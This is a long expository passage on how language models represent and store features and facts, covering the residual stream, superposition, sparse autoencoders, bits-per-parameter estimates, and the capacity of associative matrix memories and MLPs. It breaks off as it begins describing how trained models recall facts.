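# How many features a language model knows and how many its residual stream carries at once

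## Three different counts of a model's features

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. For each word or part of a word in the text, it keeps a list of numbers, which it revises many times before making a prediction. The length of that list is the model's width, *d*. *How might LLMs store facts* (Sanderson and Sun, 2024) gives a width of 12,288 for GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives a range from hundreds for small models to tens of thousands for large ones.

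Models of this kind answer questions about millions of people, places, chemicals, court cases and software libraries. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, asks how a network with only thousands of dimensions per layer can represent the millions of concepts it seems to know. This is hardest to explain if each concept needs its own number. *Representational Capacity* (2026) illustrates that naive scheme with a width of three, where (1, 0, 0) might stand for "cat" and (0, 1, 0) for "dog", which leaves room for one more concept. Under the same scheme, GPT-3 could represent only 12,288 concepts because its width is 12,288.

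Models do not follow this scheme. Part of the puzzle also comes from the word "represent", which can refer to several different counts. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, therefore separates the number of features a network can represent, the number it can read jointly, the number it can compute, and the size of the list a researcher chooses when searching for them. For the puzzle about width, we first need to settle whether we are counting features in the whole model on any text, in one layer on any text, or in one layer at one word of one text.

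### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and each token occupies a position. "Michael Jordan plays" has three tokens and so three positions. An embedding table gives each token a starting vector of *d* numbers, which is the same wherever the token appears. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) compares this vector to a definition without context, because "bank" starts with the same vector in a text about rivers as in one about loans.

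The vectors then pass through a series of layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer has an attention part and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). The attention part consists of several heads. Each head copies selected information from the current and earlier positions into the current one, so an earlier "mud" or "fish" can determine what "bank" means. The MLP takes the vector at one position, passes it through a wider row of units called neurons (four times *d* of them in GPT-3), and produces a new vector of *d* numbers. It processes each position separately, so only attention moves information between positions. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) includes this restriction in its formal description of the architecture.

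Both parts add their result to the vector they have read. Neither overwrites it. After layer 16, then, the vector at a position equals the embedding plus everything that the heads and MLPs of layers 1 to 16 have added there. Elhage and colleagues call this running total the residual stream, and they think of it as a communication channel, because it does no processing of its own and all layers communicate through it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still rests on the same sum. (The sum leaves out a step before each reading that rescales the vector to a standard size.)

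The model produces one such vector for each position after each layer. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so a three-token prompt gives 288 vectors, each 12,288 numbers long. The model computes new vectors for every text, but its weights stay the same. The weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine what each head and MLP does.

### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) gives the loosest definition: any function that assigns a number to a text. The function might indicate whether the text is a question, is about dogs, or should be followed by a number. This definition suits proofs but is very broad, since "about cats or cars" would also count as a feature.

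Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions of a feature in *Toy Models of Superposition* and were not fully happy with any of them. Defining a feature as any function of the input includes arbitrary mixtures. If features are instead properties that people can understand, the definition excludes whatever a network discovers before people do. They leaned towards defining features as properties that a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron to, but conceded that this is slightly circular. A count of features can only be as precise as the definition it uses, and researchers have not agreed on one.

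There is more agreement on the form that features take. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a feature corresponds to a direction in the space of *d* dimensions, and the vector is a sum of such directions, each multiplied by a strength:

x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ

Here aᵢ is the direction of feature i, zᵢ is its strength on the current input, and *m* is the number of features that have a direction at that layer. Most of the strengths are zero on any one input. In *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, Beckmann (2026) pictures each direction as a slider that heads and MLPs push up or down. For a property that comes in degrees, such as loudness, the slider's setting may track the degree. Beckmann and Queloz caution that for an entity like the Golden Gate Bridge, the setting is closer to how strongly the text brings the bridge to mind.

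To use a feature, the next layer has to measure it. The simplest way is a linear read-out, which multiplies the vector number by number with a fixed list of weights and adds up the products. This dot product is large when two vectors point the same way and zero when they are orthogonal (at right angles). If all feature directions were orthogonal, every read-out would be exact, but the model could represent at most *d* features. In superposition, the model represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are only nearly orthogonal. This causes interference, a false signal that the features present add to the read-out of another feature.

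The networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* are small enough to show this on paper. One of them has to fit five features into two dimensions. When all five occur often, the network represents the two most important ones at right angles and drops the rest. When each feature is absent 80% of the time, it represents four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represents all five, with directions spread like the corners of a pentagon, so that neighbours are 72 degrees apart. If each direction has length 1, a feature present at strength 1 causes a false reading of about 0.31 on each neighbour and about −0.81 on each of the two directions further away. A nonlinear step after the read-out can discard the negative readings and some of the small positive ones.

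Two dimensions have little room for nearly orthogonal directions, but a high-dimensional space can fit far more than *d* of them, and the number grows exponentially with *d*. Sanderson and Sun cite an estimate that well over 40 billion directions fit in a space of GPT-3's width if every pair is at least 85 degrees apart. This estimate counts the available directions but doesn't establish how many features can be present together.

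Some features need more than one direction. Engels, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle and the months in another. When they altered these circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, the models' answers to questions like "two days from Monday" changed accordingly, so the models use the circles to answer. The circle of days could count as one feature or seven, so any exact total depends on convention. Treating each feature as a single direction is still accurate enough for counts in the millions.

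### What a sparse autoencoder does

Looking at the *d* numbers doesn't reveal the feature directions, because each number mixes contributions from many features. Researchers usually look for them with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network trained on vectors collected from one layer of the model. Its first half turns a vector into a much longer list of strengths and sets the negative ones to zero. Its second half multiplies each remaining strength by a learned direction and adds up the results. Training penalises both the difference between this sum and the original vector and the total strength used, so the SAE learns to rebuild each vector from few nonzero entries. Each entry in the list is called a latent, and the average number of latents active per token is the SAE's L0.

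In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, on the middle layer of Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. Many of the latents had a clear meaning. One, for example, responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. In all three SAEs, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, although the largest SAE had 32 times as many latents as the smallest.

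A latent is an estimate of a feature, and the estimate can be wrong. The three SAEs accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the vectors, so up to 35% may be unexplained. About 65% of the latents in the largest SAE never activated during a test on 10 million tokens, which leaves only about 12 million that did. Larger SAEs can also split one latent into several. A single "San Francisco" latent in the smallest SAE corresponds to two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. All three SAEs were trained on the same model, so at least part of the growth in these counts comes from the researchers' choice of SAE. The training penalty also affects the figure of 300.

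### Stock, layer dictionary and active set

The stock, *M*, counts everything the whole model can represent or recall on at least one input, including concepts, entities and facts. It covers all layers, but a feature that appears at twenty layers counts once. A fact is a link between features, usually with a subject, a relation and an object, as in (Paris, capital of, France). *N* counts only the facts.

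The layer dictionary, *m*, contains every feature that has a direction in a single layer, whether or not a given input activates it. Different layers can have different dictionaries. Templeton and colleagues chose the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet partly because they expected to find the model's most interesting abstract features there.

The active set is the set of features present on one input at one layer and one position, and *k* is its size. It is a subset of that layer's dictionary, which is a subset of the stock, so *k* ≤ *m* ≤ *M*. Each position has its own active set, so a text of a thousand tokens has a thousand active sets at each layer, which together can contain many more than *k* features.

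Beckmann makes a similar distinction, borrowed from the philosophy of mind. A model that has learned that Michael Jordan plays basketball has a standing disposition, a link that stays in its weights even while it is processing a soup recipe. A basketball feature appears in the residual stream only when a text triggers that link. The disposition is always part of the stock, while the feature is part of an active set only as long as it is in the residual stream.

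The list of features an SAE finds can be shorter than the model's full stock. When Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet for the boroughs of London, it listed them all, and it could name tens of streets in many of them. Yet the researchers found matches for only about 60% of the boroughs among their 34 million latents. They concluded that the model has many more features than they had extracted. They also pointed out that a model can represent New York City without a dedicated feature by combining "large non-capital city" with "in New York State". Under either explanation, the absence of a latent is poor evidence that the model doesn't know something.

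### One prompt, three counts

Suppose a model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096 reads "Michael Jordan plays", an example that both Beckmann and Sanderson and Sun use. The model has a stock of 50 million features, a dictionary of 10 million at layer 16, and an active set of 120 at "Jordan" after that layer. These figures are invented, as are the strengths and layer numbers below.

The stock includes everything the model could recall about the name: the championships, the number 23, the time in baseball, the shoes, the river and kingdom of Jordan, and the other Michael Jordans. It also includes unrelated facts, such as the boiling point of ethanol. The dictionary at layer 16 is narrower, with directions for "basketball", "Chicago Bulls" and "country in the Middle East", and some ten million more for texts unrelated to sport.

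At "Jordan" the vector begins as the bare embedding, which fits the river as well as the player. An attention head copies "Michael" over from the position before. An MLP responds to the two names together and adds a feature for the player, and further up another MLP responds to the player and adds what the weights associate with him. A small computation of this sort, which turns some features into others, is a circuit. Halfway up the model, the active set might look like this:

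| Feature present at "Jordan" after layer 16 | Strength | What wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan, the player | 6.0 | MLP, layer 5 |
| plays basketball | 3.2 | MLP, layer 9 |
| Chicago Bulls | 2.5 | MLP, layer 9 |
| the token is "Jordan" | 2.1 | embedding |
| a famous person | 1.8 | MLP, layer 7 |
| the previous token is "Michael" | 1.4 | attention head, layer 2 |
| the text is in English | 0.9 | attention head, layer 3 |
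| 113 others | below 0.8 | various |

That is 120 features out of the 10 million that the layer could represent, or 12 in a million. The vector does not represent the boiling point of ethanol or, in this illustration, the shoes.

The neighbouring positions have their own active features. At "Michael", the model can at best guess which player is meant, because attention heads look only backwards and can't carry information from "Jordan" to an earlier position. The vector at "plays" starts out representing a verb. In Beckmann's version of the example, a later attention head then copies the basketball information from "Jordan" into that vector, and the model uses it to predict the next word.

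## How much a model knows, in bits and in features

The stock of 50 million features in the Michael Jordan example was made up. Researchers have estimated the stock of real models in bits of information and in features. The estimates in bits are fairly exact, but most come from small models that learned artificial facts. The best-known estimates in features come from a large commercial model, and nobody knows how far they fall short of the total.

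### Bits per parameter

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Picking one of 200 equally likely cities takes log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits. The unit is hard to apply to real knowledge, because one real fact often helps a model guess another. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided this problem by inventing people and drawing their attributes at random. A model can then answer questions about these people reliably only if it has stored the answers. Each person's attributes carry about 47.6 bits:

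| Attribute | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 67,200 | 16.04 |
| University | 300 | 8.23 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.04 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.64 |
| Field of study | 100 | 6.64 |
| Pronoun | 2 | 1.00 |

The biographies also mention the city where the person works, but this follows from the employer and adds no bits.

Each biography consists of six short sentences, and in the main experiments their order and wording changed each time the same person appeared in training. Allen-Zhu and Li call each appearance an exposure. They trained GPT-2-style models with 1 million to 500 million parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) on sets of 10,000 to 10 million people. They then measured each model's uncertainty about the tokens that carry facts, ignoring the filler around them. A model that splits its probability equally between two universities has stored one bit less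 than a model that puts it all on the right one. Learning which of 160 million possible names are in use adds another 4 to 14 bits per person, depending on the size of the set.

After 1,000 exposures per person, the best models stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and no model stored more than 2.3. Depth and width made little difference. After 100 exposures, the models stored about 1 bit per parameter. They had learned more than the wording of the biographies, since with some further training they could answer direct questions, such as when a person's birthday was. Rounding the parameters from 16 bits to 8 after training barely reduced their capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

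Allen-Zhu and Li also tested mixture-of-experts models, which split part of each layer into blocks and use only a few of the blocks for each token. A model with 32 blocks used only 8.8% of its parameters for each token, yet it stored only 1.3 times less knowledge than an ordinary model with the same total number of parameters. The amount such a model knows therefore depends on all its weights, including those it doesn't use for the current token.

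Other researchers have since adopted the biographies as a standard test. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) applies it to models that run the same layers several times, and a later part of the original series, *Physics of Language Models* (2025), uses it, with 100 exposures, to compare architectures.

Morris and colleagues, in *How much can language models memorize?*, estimate a higher capacity, about 3.6 bits per parameter. They used random sequences, which contain no pattern, so a model can predict them only by memorising them. As the datasets grew, the number of memorised bits rose and then levelled off. They divided this maximum by the number of parameters to get the capacity per parameter. Their models had between 500,000 and 1.5 billion parameters.

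The difference between 2 and 3.6 probably comes from what each test counts. In the random-sequence test, every token counts, and the model only has to continue a text it has already seen. In the biography test, the model must also learn English sentences, which don't count, and must produce the right attribute after a name whatever the order and wording. So 3.6 is closer to the raw storage capacity of the weights, and 2 is closer to the capacity left for facts that a model can use. Differences in training may also matter, since the biography figure doubles between 100 and 1,000 exposures.

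### What 70 billion parameters could hold

At 2 bits each, 70 billion parameters can hold 140 billion bits, enough for about 2.9 billion synthetic biographies of 47.6 bits each, not counting names. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters can hold 14 billion bits, more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined.

A model with 70 billion parameters might have a residual stream vector of 8,192 numbers. At 16 bits per number, the vector takes 131,072 bits. The weights could hold about a million times as much information, even if the model could use every bit of the vector. The vector can be so much smaller because it holds only the features active at once, not all the features the model knows.

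The figure of 140 billion bits is a ceiling under ideal training. It extrapolates from models with at most 500 million parameters to one 140 times larger. The number of biographies is only a calculation, since the scheme has just 160 million names. To reach the ceiling, the model would have to be trained on each biography about 1,000 times, for a total of 2.9 trillion readings, whereas much of what people write down appears on the web only a handful of times.

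Ordinary training data also contains a lot of text with little worth storing. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed biographies with seven times as much junk text, models that saw each biography 100 times stored 20 times less about the people than they did without the junk. If the same loss applied to a model with 70 billion parameters, it would hold 3.5 billion bits, or 74 million biographies. Even after 1,000 exposures to each biography, models trained with junk stored 1.3 times less than models trained without it for 100 exposures. Putting a special token in front of every biography, comparable to the name of a reliable website, reduced the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2.

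*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) reports a sharper effect when biographies are a small part of a large body of web text. Models memorised almost none of the biographies below a critical share of the data, even after long training, but quickly memorised more above it. Model size had a similar threshold. The paper suggests that a model with limited capacity prioritises whatever reduces its prediction errors most, so rare biographies get low priority.

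### Estimates for real models

Companies rarely publish the size of their best models. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tried to infer model size from how many obscure facts a model can recall. The test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of difficulty. Some ask when a bridge or museum opened, and others ask for a computer scientist's field and one piece of their work. Li excluded questions that a model could answer by reasoning, and dropped 89 more because a name or label was ambiguous or the answer key was wrong.

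Li then gave the test to 93 models with known sizes, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size. The rise is steady because models become able to answer each tier of questions at a different size, with common facts first and rare ones last. The same relationship can be used to estimate a model's size from its score. For GPT-5.5, the estimate is about 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% range from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

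These estimates could be off by a factor of about three in either direction, and they count a refusal to answer as not knowing the answer. The estimates for Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 fall from 1.3 trillion parameters to 538 billion and then 236 billion, which Li attributes to more frequent refusals rather than smaller models. The method does not measure how many bits per parameter real models store. It shows that recall of rare facts follows model size closely, and that at a given size, models released between 2023 and 2026 hardly improved at this recall, although they improved a lot at reasoning.

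How much of a model's capacity goes to such facts is a separate matter. Li divides the parameters into three shares, for facts, for skills such as reasoning, and for language. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, argue that the budget for arbitrary facts is orders of magnitude below the raw parameter count. Their argument starts from an inequality:

bits about random facts ≤ total bits learned − bits about structure

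"Structure" here means grammar, logic and other regularities. It helps with nearly every prediction, so training favours it and leaves the remaining capacity for random facts. Total capacity is also limited, because the usual techniques for making a model work on new text discourage memorising the training text. Guo and Li cite an experiment by Pan and colleagues in which a model with 253 million parameters correctly answered only about 40% of questions about invented people who appeared four times in training.

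The inequality holds if the random facts are independent of the structure, as it assumes, but it doesn't determine how large the share of structure is. The claim about orders of magnitude depends on general theories of why networks work on new data, and nobody has measured it on a large model. Li's results don't contradict the claim, because recall can scale with model size even if facts take up a small share of the parameters, as long as that share is similar across models.

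Knowing how many bits a model stores would not be enough to determine how many facts it knows. Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, consider facts with ten equally likely answers, which need 3.32 bits each. A memory of 160 bits can hold 48 of them perfectly. If a learner tries to store 96 in the same space, their formula implies that at least 26% of its answers will be wrong, so at most about 71 will be right. A model can thus give a wrong answer about something it read in training and partly stored. Some facts also follow from others. A stored birth date answers questions about the year, the month and who is older, so *N*, the number of facts a model can produce, may be larger than the number of independent facts in its weights.

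### Searching for the features of Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues trained their three SAEs on the residual stream rather than the output of a single MLP, partly because several layers may jointly write one feature. Most of the latents they found were not copies of neurons. For 82% of the latents they sampled from the smallest SAE, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the latent.

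The researchers tested how complete the dictionaries were by giving the model short phrases, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and noting the five strongest latents at the last token. Claude 3 Sonnet described what each latent responds to, and a person judged whether the description singled out the concept. A description that mentioned only physicists of the mid-20th century would fail, but one that added "especially Richard Feynman" would just pass. This procedure produced the 60% figure for London's boroughs, all of which the model could name.

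They then took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. Whether an SAE had a latent for a concept depended mainly on how often the concept's name occurred in the data. In all three SAEs, a concept had an even chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents (those that ever activate). For the largest SAE, which had 12 million live latents, this threshold was slightly under one mention per 12 million tokens. By the same rule, an SAE would need about a billion live latents to have an even chance of representing a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

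That last figure extrapolates a pattern from three dictionaries to one about 80 times larger, so it is only a rough guide. The pattern also has two possible causes, since the SAEs were trained on text much like Claude 3 Sonnet's training text. A rare concept may be missing because the model has no direction for it or because the SAE was trained on too few examples of it.

Templeton and colleagues believed they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding all the features. They had no estimate of the total, and expected that extracting the features of every layer with current methods would take more computing power than training the model did. The 12 million live latents don't give a firm upper or lower bound on *m*, the layer dictionary, because rare features are missing from the list and several latents may be fragments of a single feature.

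### Why facts and features are different units

A model doesn't need a separate direction for each fact it can state, because its weights can turn the features of a subject and a relation into the feature of an object. The missing boroughs therefore don't suggest missing features.

The synthetic biographies show how far the counts of bits and features can diverge. Suppose a model has learned about 10 million of these people, each with six random attributes. It then knows 60 million facts, which take at least 476 million bits. The attributes have only 1,105 possible values in all: 12 months, 28 days, 200 years, 200 cities, 300 universities, 100 fields of study, 263 employers and 2 pronouns. The names combine parts from lists of 400, 400 and 1,000. In principle, about 2,900 directions are therefore enough to describe every name and attribute value. The model may also give each person a direction,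 but even then the facts outnumber the features six to one. Learning about another 10 million people would double the number of facts but add no new attribute values.

Li's test hints at the same separation in real models. For the most prominent entities, the models answered 73% of the questions asking for a name but only 47% of those asking for a founding year. Texts about a famous bridge often repeat its name but seldom mention when it opened. A model may well have a feature for the bridge without linking it to the year, so finding the feature doesn't establish which facts the model knows about the bridge.

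### Is there a definite list of features?

Any count of features assumes that there is a definite list to count, but there may not be one. If a model represents coloured shapes with three features for colour and three for shape, an SAE with enough latents could learn the nine combinations instead, and the model would appear to have nine features rather than six. An SAE of unlimited size could devote a latent to every vector in its training data. It is also unclear which ordinary concepts should count as features. "Greyhound" may be a feature, or it may be "dog" combined with a few others. Since a model can keep combining concepts indefinitely, no finite list will contain everything it can represent.

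The last step is correct for combinations but not for the parts. Composition shortens the list of parts. Six features can represent nine coloured shapes, for example, and a few more features for size would let them represent many more combinations. It is still unclear which division into parts is right, but researchers can settle this by convention. For instance, they could fix how accurately a dictionary must rebuild the vectors, then choose the dictionary that gives the shortest description, counting both the list of parts and their strengths. The resulting number would depend on the accuracy they chose, but they could compare it between models.

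Experiments can also show that a particular direction affects a model's output. When Templeton and colleagues raised a latent for errors in code to three times its highest normal strength, Claude 3 Sonnet responded to correct code with an error message. This result supports counting that direction as something the model uses, but it can't show that the direction has no parts or that the list of features is complete.

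A deeper version of the objection is that some knowledge has no features at all. A model may move a chess knight correctly because many small circuits together produce legal moves, without any direction that stands for the rule. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called such knowledge tacit. Even a perfect dictionary would not include it, so a list of features can't be a full inventory of what a model knows. The weights still have to store it, so it uses some of the model's capacity in bits, but it takes up no room in the residual stream until a circuit writes a result there.

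## How weights store facts and write a few features when asked

To recall that Paris is the capital of France, a model has to turn a vector that represents Paris into one that represents France. Its weights can do this because multiplying a vector by a matrix gives another vector. A single matrix can store far more of these links than the vectors have dimensions.

### A memory in one matrix

Let v be the key, here the vector for "Paris", and u the value, here the vector for "France". Both have *d* numbers and length 1. Their outer product, written u vᵀ, is a table with *d* rows and *d* columns. The entry in row i and column j is the i-th number of u times the j-th number of v. Multiplying this table by an input x gives

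(u vᵀ) x = u (v · x)

The output is the "France" vector multiplied by the dot product of the input with the key, "Paris". If the input is "Paris", the dot product is 1 and the output is "France". An input orthogonal to "Paris" gives an output of zero.

To store more pairs, we add their outer products to the same table. Teuvo Kohonen described this design in 1972, and Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, use it as their starting point. With p pairs, the matrix is

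W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + uₚvₚᵀ

and multiplying it by the first key gives

W v₁ = u₁ + u₂ (v₂ · v₁) + … + uₚ (vₚ · v₁)

The first term is the right value, and the others are noise that would vanish only if all the keys were orthogonal. Two random directions have a dot product of about 1/√*d*, positive or negative, which is 1/64 when the width *d* is 4,096. Each wrong value therefore enters the output at about 1/64 of its full size.

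These small contributions add up to noise with a length of about √(*p*/*d*). With *p* = 100,000 pairs and a width of *d* = 4,096, that is about five times the length of the value we want. Retrieval still works because the noise spreads over all 4,096 dimensions, so little of it lies along any one value. To identify the answer, we take the dot product of the output with every stored value and pick the highest score. The right value scores about 1. A wrong value's score is the sum of about *p* terms, each the product of two overlaps of size 1/√*d*, so each term is about 1/*d*. The terms have random signs, so their sum grows only with the square root of *p*, and a typical wrong value scores about √*p*/*d*.

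With many candidates, some false scores are much higher than the typical one. The largest of p random scores is about √(2 log p) times the typical size, where log is the natural logarithm. For a width of 4,096, this gives:

| Pairs stored (p) | Score of the right value | Typical false score | Largest false score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | about 1 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| 100,000 | about 1 | 0.08 | 0.37 |
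| 628,000 | about 1 | 0.19 | 1.00 |
| 1,000,000 | about 1 | 0.24 | 1.28 |

At about 628,000 pairs, or 153 times the width of the vectors, the best wrong value scores as high as the right one. If the keys had to be orthogonal, the matrix could store only 4,096 pairs, as Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) point out in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*. Letting the keys overlap causes the noise but also allows the matrix to store many more pairs.

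### The exact limit

Setting the largest false score equal to 1 gives *d*² = 2p log p. Barnfield and colleagues proved that this estimate is the true limit for large random keys and values. If *d*² is larger than 2p log p by any fixed percentage, some matrix almost certainly retrieves every pair, and if it is smaller, almost certainly no matrix does. To prove the second case, they write a separate requirement for each wrong value, that the right value must score higher than it. They then show that adding these requirements together with positive weights would make zero greater than zero, so no matrix can meet them all.

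Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, express the same limit as a load, p log p / *d*², with a maximum of 1/2. They explain this form by noting that a fixed matrix ranks the correct answer first among p candidates with probability 1/p, so it gets all p pairs right with a probability of about e^(−p log p). Choosing the *d*² weights can overcome these odds only if p log p grows no faster than *d*². At the limit, p is close to *d*² in size, so log p is close to 2 log *d* and the number of pairs is on the order of *d*²/log *d*.

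The plain sum of outer products doesn't reach this limit. It is certain to work only up to a load of 1/8, or about 174,000 pairs at a width of 4,096, because the right score also varies. Among hundreds of thousands of keys, a few will have both an unusually low right score and an unusually high false one. Barnfield and colleagues fix this by reserving a small share of the dimensions to strengthen only the pairs that fail. Giorlandino and colleagues found that trained matrices instead keep nearly all the right scores just above the highest false score, with little variation.

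At the limit, the matrix stores about 0.7 bits per weight, compared with the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured in whole models. Matrices of practical size may store somewhat more pairs than the formula predicts, as they did in experiments by Giorlandino and colleagues, because the limit becomes accurate only very slowly as *d* grows. Barnfield and colleagues conjecture a correction that would raise the figure of 628,000 to about 860,000.

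The logarithm comes from requiring the right value to score higher than every other candidate. If later layers can refine the memory's output, it may be enough for the right value to rank near the top. Barnfield and colleagues show that the number of pairs can then grow in proportion to *d*², without the logarithm. By their formula, a matrix of width 4,096 could store about 2 million pairs and place nearly every right value in the top 1% of candidates.

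All these results assume random directions, but a trained model gives related things similar directions. "Paris" and "Lyon" probably overlap more than two random vectors would, so the noise between them is larger. The figures show how capacity grows with *d*, but they don't measure any particular model's capacity.

### An MLP as a list of keys and values

Most of the weights in a transformer are in its MLPs, which consist of two matrices with a nonlinear step between them. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed reading these matrices as a memory. Each neuron has a key, which is its list of input weights, and a value, which is its list of output weights. The output of the MLP is then

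f(v₁ · x) u₁ + f(v₂ · x) u₂ + …

with one term per neuron. This differs from the matrix memory only in the function f, which sets negative numbers to zero in the model they studied.

That function lets a neuron respond to a combination of features. Suppose a neuron's key is the sum of the directions for "Michael" and "Jordan", and the neuron subtracts 1.5 before applying f. If only one name is present at strength 1, the result is −0.5, which f turns into zero. If both are present, the result is 0.5, and the MLP adds half of the neuron's value to the residual stream. The value might be the sum of the directions for "plays basketball" and "Chicago Bulls". Beckmann notes that the same calculation works if the feature for the player is spread over many neurons, because the weights still link one direction to another.

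Geva and colleagues tested their interpretation on a model with 16 layers and 4,096 neurons per layer. They chose 160 neurons at random, collected the 25 texts that activated each one most, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. Patterns in the lower layers were mostly about wording, such as texts ending in "substitutes", while those in the upper layers were more often about topics, such as television shows.

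The evidence that a neuron's value predicts what follows its pattern is weaker. In the upper layers, a value's top-ranked word matched the actual next word in up to 3.5% of cases, which is thousands of times better than chance but still low. In the first ten layers, the rate was close to zero, possibly because values there don't correspond directly to words.

The experiment also suggests that a layer's output depends on many neurons together. A typical text activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top prediction for the next word differed from the top prediction of every single neuron. Researchers still use the key and value interpretation, for instance in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), but this interpretation doesn't require each neuron to store one fact.

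### Why one neuron per fact wastes capacity

In a model with a width of 4,096, a neuron has 4,096 input weights and 4,096 output weights. Using it for a single fact takes 8,192 weights, though the fact may need far fewer. Picking one answer out of a million takes about 20 bits, which 10 weights can store at 2 bits each. If each neuron stored one fact, an MLP with 16,384 neurons could store only 16,384 facts.

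A choice among N answers takes log N bits (up to a constant), so N facts need a number of weights at least proportional to N log N. The number of facts any memory can store therefore grows at most in proportion to its number of parameters divided by the logarithm of that number. For the MLP above, which has about 134 million weights, that ratio is about 7 million. The true maximum may differ from this by a constant factor, but it is hundreds of times more than one fact per neuron.

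Nichani and colleagues showed that an MLP can come close to this rate, but their method loses a factor that grows with a high power of the logarithm. Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, removed the loss by storing a short code for each answer:

1. They multiply each answer's vector by a random matrix to get a code of m numbers. The code can be short because m only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of possible answers.
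2. They set half of the MLP's input weights at random. To find the other half, they solve a system of linear equations that makes every key produce the code of its answer.
3. A final matrix expands the code to *d* numbers. The result isn't exactly the answer's vector, but it scores higher with the right answer than with any other.

Each fact therefore takes about 2m weights, instead of the thousands the naive method needs. The code has to be longer if the answers' vectors are close together and so harder to tell apart.

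Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, reach the same rate with a method closer to the matrix memory. Their MLP first turns the input into m new numbers, each the product of two random dot products with the input. This step roughly squares the overlap between any two keys, so an overlap of 0.1 becomes 0.01, plus a random error that shrinks as m grows. The output weights are again a sum of outer products, one per fact, between the answer and the transformed key. The noise is proportional to

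√(N log N / (m*d*))

so the number of facts is limited by m*d*, the size of the output matrix, much as *d*² limits a single matrix. They also prove that any MLP can be rewritten as a memory of this type, if one first rescales its hidden numbers.

Both methods need more parameters than ordinary training to store the same facts. Dugan and colleagues needed about 20 times as many as a trained MLP, and the best version by Garcia and colleagues needed 6 to 10 times as many. The constructions show that an MLP can achieve the best possible growth rate, but not that training finds the same solution.

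They may also explain why facts are so hard to find in single neurons. In Dugan and colleagues' method, every fact depends on many neurons whose weights are partly random and partly the solution of a large system of equations. Looking at one of these neurons would reveal no particular fact, even though the MLP outputs the correct answer to every question.

### A full memory is harder to use

An MLP that gives the right answer for an exact key may fail for a slightly different input. Inside a transformer, the input never matches the key exactly, because it also includes whatever attention heads have copied from other words and, in a full language model, features unrelated to the fact.

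Garcia and colleagues measured the consequences with sequences of meaningless tokens that contain a single key. They froze an MLP that had learned the answers and placed it after an attention layer that had to pick out the key. The MLP stored all the facts once each right answer scored even slightly higher than its competitors. But the whole transformer reached high accuracy only when this lead, which they call the margin, was clearly above zero. Adding more meaningless tokens made the attention layer's output less exact.

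Storing more facts reduces the margin. By the formula above, noise grows roughly with the square root of the number of facts. An MLP storing a quarter of its maximum number of facts would have about half the noise of a full one, which leaves a margin of about half the right answer's score. At the maximum, there is no margin left to absorb errors in the input.

Dugan and colleagues found another form of this conflict when they increased an MLP's capacity by stretching the space of keys and answers so that crowded vectors moved apart. The stretched MLPs stored more facts, but transformers could retrieve a smaller share of them. In these MLPs, a small change in the input caused a large change in the output, and this sensitivity predicted how well a transformer could use the MLP.

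These experiments used one-layer transformers, and Dugan and colleagues had to remove the residual connections to make their MLPs work well. A real model adds the MLP's output to a residual stream that already contains other features. This probably makes a safe margin more important, though the experiments don't measure by how much.

### How a trained model recalls a fact

Researchers have traced recall in trained models with prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the model should continue with "Apple". Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, describe three steps:

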